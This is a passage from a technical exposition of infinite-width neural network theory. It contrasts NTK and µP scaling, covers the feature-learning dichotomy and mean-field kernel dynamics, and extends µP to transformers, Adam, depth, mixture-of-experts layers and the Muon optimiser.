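$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt n}\sum_{j=1}^n v_j\,\phi(\omega_jx)\ \ \text{(NTK)},\qquad f(x)=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n v_j\,\phi(\omega_jx)\ \ \text{(µP)},$$

where all $v_j$ and $\omega_j$ start as standard Gaussians. The learning rate is $\eta$ for NTK scaling and $\eta n$ for µP. These µP exponents differ from the table, but they give the same training trajectory, because adding $\theta$ to every $a_l$ and subtracting $\theta$ from every $b_l$ and $2\theta$ from $c$ changes nothing. For one hidden layer, µP is also known as mean-field scaling.

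Take one step on a single example $(x_0,y_0)$ with squared error, and let $e=y_0-f(x_0)$. Each unit changes by

$$\omega_j\leftarrow\omega_j+s\,v_j\,\phi'(\omega_jx_0)\,x_0,\qquad v_j\leftarrow v_j+s\,\phi(\omega_jx_0),$$

with $s=\eta e/\sqrt n$ under NTK scaling and $s=\eta e$ under µP. So the weights of an individual unit stop moving as the width grows under NTK scaling, but keep moving under µP.

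For ReLU we can compute the effect exactly. Let $x_0=1$ and $\eta=1$, and choose the target so that $e=1$. Each unit is a point $(\omega_j,v_j)$ in the plane, and it contributes to the new output at $x=1$ only if $\omega_j>0$ and $\omega_j+sv_j>0$. These conditions define a wedge, as in the original ReLU integral, and integrating over it gives

$$\mathbb E[v\,\phi(\omega)]=s+\frac1\pi\Bigl(\frac{s^2}2-s\arctan s\Bigr)$$

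after the step. The table gives averages over the random initial weights, all at $x=x'=1$. The feature kernel is $\frac1n\sum_j\phi(\omega_jx)\phi(\omega_jx')$, and the NTK includes the factor $n$ from the µP learning rate.

| Quantity | Before the step | NTK, $n=100$ | NTK, $n=10{,}000$ | NTK, $n\to\infty$ | µP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change $s$ in an active unit, per unit of $v_j$ or $\omega_j$ | – | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |
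| Change in the output | – | 0.984 | 0.998 | 1 | 0.909 |
| Feature kernel | 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.500 | 0.5 | 0.909 |
| NTK | 1 | 0.979 | 0.997 | 1 | 1.818 |

Under NTK scaling, the output changes, but both kernels are averages over units that barely change, so they stay fixed in the infinite-width limit. Under µP, every active unit changes by a finite amount, and both kernels nearly double in one step.

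The change in the output also stops being proportional to the learning rate. Doubling $\eta$ multiplies the change by 2.12 in the µP example, compared with 2 for a fixed kernel.

### Either a fixed kernel or learned features

Yang and Hu classified all choices of exponents for fully connected networks. They call a parameterisation stable if, as width grows, activations at initialisation stay finite and non-vanishing in size, and activations and outputs do not blow up during training. They call it non-trivial if training changes the output in the limit. They compute a number $r$ from the exponents such that training changes the last hidden layer's activations by an amount of order $n^{-r}$. In the table of exponents, $r$ is $\frac12$ for the first two rows and 0 for µP.

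Their theorem says that every stable and non-trivial parameterisation has one of two kinds of limit:

- If $r=0$, the activations change by a finite amount and the feature kernel moves.
- If $r>0$, the activations do not change, and the output follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel.

A network provably cannot both learn features and have a fixed kernel if its activation function is tanh or a smooth approximation of ReLU and the number of training steps stays fixed as the width grows. Some assumption about the activation function is necessary, because a linear network that trains only its first layer both learns features and has a fixed kernel.

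The theorem rules out some natural ideas for improving on the NTK. For example, an equation for the output that adds higher-order terms in the errors cannot be the infinite-width limit of any parameterisation in this scheme, because in every such limit the output either follows the linear equation or also depends on the hidden layers.

The feature-learning limits also lose the connection to Gaussian processes. The output at initialisation tends to zero for every input, and the trained output is the same for every random initialisation, so there is no random function to serve as a Bayesian prior.

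Several parameterisations have $r=0$, but Yang and Hu proved that µP is the only stable one in which every weight matrix contributes as much as possible to the change. In the others, some matrices stay at their initial values in the limit. µP is useful in practice because a learning rate has a similar effect at every width. In *Tensor Programs V*, the best learning rate for a ReLU network on CIFAR-10 shifted by about a factor of 10 between widths 256 and 8,192 under the standard parameterisation. Under µP, the best learning rate at width 128 was also best at width 8,192.

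### Why the moving kernel has no formula

With one hidden layer and inputs of any dimension, a typical unit in the µP limit obeys

$$\omega_{t+1}=\omega_t+\eta e_t\,v_t\,\phi'(\omega_t\cdot x_t)\,x_t,\qquad v_{t+1}=v_t+\eta e_t\,\phi(\omega_t\cdot x_t),$$

$$f_t(x)=\mathbb E[v_t\,\phi(\omega_t\cdot x)],\qquad e_t=y_t-f_t(x_t),$$

where $(x_t,y_t)$ is the training example at step $t$. To get $e_t$, we need an expectation over the unit's state at step $t$, which already contains $e_0,\dots,e_{t-1}$, and each of those is an expectation too. The kernel after training is therefore a function of the training inputs, their targets, their order and the learning rate, in addition to the two inputs we want to compare. It isn't a function of the covariances in the layer below, so the layer-by-layer recursions of the earlier sections do not apply.

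ReLU makes the first few expectations tractable. A unit's state is a piecewise linear function of its initial weights, and each step adds a condition on whether the unit was active on that step's example. After $t$ steps, the output at a new input depends on $t+1$ such conditions, which cut the space of initial weights into cones, as in max-pooling. For up to two steps, there are at most three conditions and the integrals are elementary. After three steps there are four conditions, and for inputs with three or more dimensions the integrals contain four-dimensional orthant probabilities, which have no elementary formula in general. With a batch of three examples, there are already four conditions after the first step.

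For most other activation functions, even the first step is difficult because the expectation contains $\phi'$ nested inside $\phi$. Polynomials are an exception, since we can compute Gaussian moments exactly. But the degree of the polynomial at least doubles with each step, so after ten steps it exceeds 1,000.

Deeper networks add two complications. First, each step multiplies the initial hidden matrix $W$ by a new activation vector, which creates a new Gaussian variable correlated with all the earlier ones. Second, once the weights have moved, the activations depend on $W^\top$ through backpropagation, so the product of $W$ with these activations has a non-Gaussian part that the gradient independence assumption leaves out. Tensor programs account for both effects, so the limit is well defined at every depth, but the exact calculation takes time exponential in the number of steps. To check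 the theory, Yang and Hu computed the limit for linear and quadratic activations over a few steps and compared it with 100 random networks at each of several widths. The training losses agreed, though the quadratic networks converged more slowly.

### What can be computed

For a linear network with one hidden layer, scalar inputs and outputs, and µP scaling, four numbers describe the whole limit. A unit's weights always remain combinations of their initial values:

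$$v_t=A_tv_0+B_t\omega_0,\qquad \omega_t=C_tv_0+D_t\omega_0,\qquad f_t(x)=(A_tC_t+B_tD_t)\,x.$$

At the start, $A=D=1$ and $B=C=0$. Each step adds $\eta e_tx_t(C_t,D_t)$ to $(A_t,B_t)$ and $\eta e_tx_t(A_t,B_t)$ to $(C_t,D_t)$.

Suppose the only training example is $x=1$ with target 1, and $\eta=0.25$. The output goes from 0 to 0.5 after one step and to 0.773 after two. With a fixed kernel, it would be 0.75 after two steps. The output is higher here because the NTK grows from 2 to 2.125 in the first step. With $d$ inputs and $k$ outputs, the infinitely wide network is equivalent to a finite linear network with $d+k$ hidden units and a particular non-random initialisation, so it can be trained on real data.

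For nonlinear networks, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, replaced the exact calculation with a numerical one. They used dynamical mean-field theory, a method from statistical physics that describes a large system by one typical component and the averages that act on it. Here the component is a unit and the averages are kernels. A kernel now compares example $i$ at time $t$ with example $k$ at time $s$, so it has two time arguments. The preactivation of a typical unit is

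$$h_i(t)=u_i(t)+\gamma_0\int_0^t\sum_k\bigl[A_{ik}(t,s)+e_k(s)\,\Phi_{ik}(t,s)\bigr]\,g_k(s)\,ds.$$

The kernel $\Phi$ is the average product of activations in the layer below, and $u$ is a Gaussian process with covariance $\Phi$. The integral sums the earlier weight updates, where $g_k(s)$ is the gradient that reached the unit and $A$ is the correlation between $W$ and $W^\top$. A similar equation holds for $g$. The constant $\gamma_0$ sets the strength of feature learning. At $\gamma_0=0$ only the Gaussian $u$ remains, which is the NTK limit, and at $\gamma_0=1$ the theory agrees with that of Yang and Hu.

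The kernels depend on how the units behave, which itself depends on the kernels. Bordelon and Pehlevan therefore guess the kernels, sample many units, recompute the kernels from the samples, and repeat until the kernels converge. For a tanh network with three hidden layers trained on 10 CIFAR-10 images, the predicted kernels matched those of real networks almost perfectly from a width of about 500.

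This method takes polynomial time but still requires a lot of computation. With $m$ examples and $T$ time points, it multiplies matrices with $mT$ rows and columns, so the time grows like $m^3T^3$. For 1,000 examples and 100 time points, each kernel has $10^{10}$ entries. The method takes less computation than training an ordinary network only if that network's width is much larger than $mT$. Bordelon and Pehlevan also note that their derivation is not entirely rigorous.

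In deep linear networks, the mean-field equations reduce to matrix equations that require no sampling. The trained kernel has a closed form in the simplest case, with one hidden layer and orthonormal training inputs. Training then multiplies the feature kernel by $\sqrt{1+\gamma_0^2\|y\|^2}$ in the direction of the target vector $y$ and leaves all other directions unchanged. With $\gamma_0=1$ and $\|y\|=1$, this is an increase of 41%.

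A kernel that depends on the data can also describe a trained nonlinear network. For ReLU networks without biases and other networks that are homogeneous in their parameters, Bordelon and Pehlevan show that training with weight decay ends in kernel regression with the *final* NTK. However, we have to solve the training dynamics to get this kernel.

### Word analogies and handwritten characters

Yang and Hu tested the linear µP limit on Word2Vec, a method that learns a vector for every word by predicting words from their neighbours. The network had no activation function and one hidden layer, which provided the word vectors. They trained it on two sets of Wikipedia text with vocabularies of 71,291 and 142,276 words. They then tested it on analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?", which the model answers by adding and subtracting word vectors and choosing the word that best matches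 the result.

| Model | Accuracy, smaller text | Accuracy, larger text |
|---|---|---|
| NNGP or NTK limit | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| µP, width 256 | 41.58% | 54.24% |
| µP, width 1,024 | 42.56% | 55.69% |
| µP, infinite width | 43.31% | 56.45% |

The zeros follow from the theory because the test uses only the hidden layer. Training leaves that layer unchanged in a kernel limit, so the model picks a word at random. Finite networks get closer to the µP limit as they get wider, and the limit does best, which is more informative than the zeros.

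The second experiment was more favourable to the kernels because it tested the network's output. The task was to recognise handwritten characters from Omniglot, which contains 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets. The model was first trained on many such tasks to find a good starting point. In each test, it saw one example of each of five new characters and then had to classify further examples. The kernel limit of the linear network reached 41.68% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. A µP network with only eight hidden units reached 64.54%. The infinite-width µP limit did better still and clearly outperformed the kernels of a ReLU network, so on this task learning features helped more than a nonlinear activation function.

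### Why µP divides attention scores by $d$

The usual factor $1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is again the dimension of the queries and keys, suits an untrained network, in which queries and keys are independent. They become correlated during training, and *Tensor Programs V* points out that $q\cdot k$ then grows like $d$. If the $d$ products in $q\cdot k$ average 0.1 after some training, the factor $1/\sqrt d$ gives a score of 0.8 at $d=64$ and 6.4 at $d=4{,}096$, while $1/d$ gives 0.1 at both sizes. In experiments, the scores after one training step grew with width under the standard parameterisation but stayed bounded under µP. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) applies the same distinction to queries and keys of unit length, whose inner product is of order $1/\sqrt d$ at initialisation but can grow to order 1 when they align.

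The drawback is that attention starts out as nearly plain averaging. According to *u-μP* (2024), which combines µP with a scheme for keeping all values near unit size, this correlates the outputs for successive tokens, which makes the attention outputs grow with depth.

### Three limits of transformer training

In *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics*, Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan (2024) extended the mean-field equations to transformers trained by stochastic gradient descent and found that the result depends on which dimension goes to infinity.

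If the dimension $d$ of each head grows while the number of heads stays fixed, a stable limit requires the factor $1/d$. Keeping $1/\sqrt d$ and shrinking the updates to queries and keys leaves the scores finite, but the gradients diverge after two or more steps. With $1/d$, all heads become identical, because their scores start at zero in the limit and then follow the same deterministic equations. In image transformers with 16 heads, trained for 2,500 steps, the variance of the scores between heads fell like $1/d^2$ with the factor $1/d$, but did not fall with $1/\sqrt d$. Adding dimensions to each head could therefore increase the compute used by a µP transformer without making its attention richer.

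If the number of heads grows while $d$ stays fixed, the heads remain different, each following its own random trajectory, and averages over heads become deterministic. Hron and colleagues had found a distribution over heads at initialisation, and the mean-field theory shows that it persists while the network learns features.

As the number of blocks $L$ in a network with skip connections goes to infinity, there is a trade-off in how to scale each block's output. If it is multiplied by $1/\sqrt L$, the random contributions of the blocks add up like a random walk and give the initial kernel a rich structure, but the weights inside each block stay frozen in the limit. If $d$ also goes to infinity, the attention scores stay at zero throughout training. With a factor of $1/L$ instead, the weights inside the blocks change during training, but the random contributions average out and the initial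 kernel loses structure.

Bordelon and colleagues also trained small language models for 10,000 steps with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each entry of the gradient separately. They used $1/L$ and compared both attention factors. Adding heads helped about equally with either factor. Increasing $d$ helped substantially more with $1/\sqrt d$ than with $1/d$, as one would expect if µP heads become alike. Adding layers helped little. Their exact theory does not cover Adam, for which they relied on approximate scaling arguments.

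### Adam and other adaptive optimisers

Adam's updates have entries of about the same size at every width $n$, and its first step essentially uses only the sign of each gradient entry. When an update to a hidden matrix acts on activations correlated with it, $n$ such entries add up, so µP needs a learning rate proportional to $1/n$ for these matrices. *Tensor Programs V* derived this rule informally and supported it with experiments.

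Yang and Littwin (2023), in *Tensor Programs IVb*, later proved that the corresponding limit exists. They had to extend the tensor program language because earlier versions could not apply a function such as the sign to every entry of an $n\times n$ gradient matrix. Their results cover any optimiser that processes gradients entry by entry, and include both the fixed-kernel and the µP limits for any architecture the language can express. As before, a network either learns features or follows a kernel equation, but with Adam that equation is no longer linear in the errors.

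### Depth

*Tensor Programs VI* (2023) classified the ways block outputs and learning rates can scale with depth, taking the width to infinity first and then the depth. When each block has a single layer, the optimal scaling is Depth-µP, which uses the factor $1/\sqrt L$ and maximises both feature learning and the diversity of features across layers. In experiments, good learning rates carried over from shallow networks to deep ones. But the paper found that when blocks contain several layers, as in transformers, every infinite-depth limit in its classification has fundamental limitations, such as the frozen weights that Bordelon and colleagues describe.

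### Mixture-of-experts layers

A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The number of experts and their width are further dimensions that can grow. *μ-Parametrization for Mixture of Experts* (2025) described extending µP to such models as an open challenge. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) derives training equations in which each layer's effect is an average over experts, in the style of the mean-field theory above. In its experiments on web text, good hyperparameters transferred between model sizes, including when a softmax replaced the sigmoid that weights the experts. The equations support the scaling rule, but they are not a limit theorem like that of Yang and Littwin.

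### Muon and the spectral condition

The optimiser Muon computes the singular value decomposition $U\Sigma V^\top$ of each gradient matrix and uses $UV^\top$ as the update, which sets all nonzero singular values to 1. Each entry of the update can depend on every entry of the gradient, so Yang and Littwin do not cover Muon.

Researchers derive µP rules for Muon from a condition on the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. For a matrix with $n_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $n_{\text{out}}$ outputs, the weights and their updates should both have a spectral norm of order $\sqrt{n_{\text{out}}/n_{\text{in}}}$. If the activations have entries of order 1, the preactivations and their changes then do too. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) proved that µP satisfies the condition throughout training at sufficiently large width, and that no other stable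 parameterisation in Yang and Hu's scheme does. The theorem covers optimisers that tensor programs can express, including Adam.

Muon's update has spectral norm 1, so the learning rate for square hidden matrices does not need to change with width. For other shapes, multiplying the update by $\sqrt{n_{\text{out}}/n_{\text{in}}}$ is enough. *Extending μP* (2026) derives this rule and finds that the best learning rate transfers across widths in Llama 2 models. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) derives a rule for Muon that also covers depth.

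These derivations determine how large the updates should be but do not identify the limit the network approaches. *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (2026) adds that rigorous analyses of µP usually cover only a fixed number of steps, and that choosing the right scaling with width does not guarantee that the weights keep the required spectral norm over a long training run.
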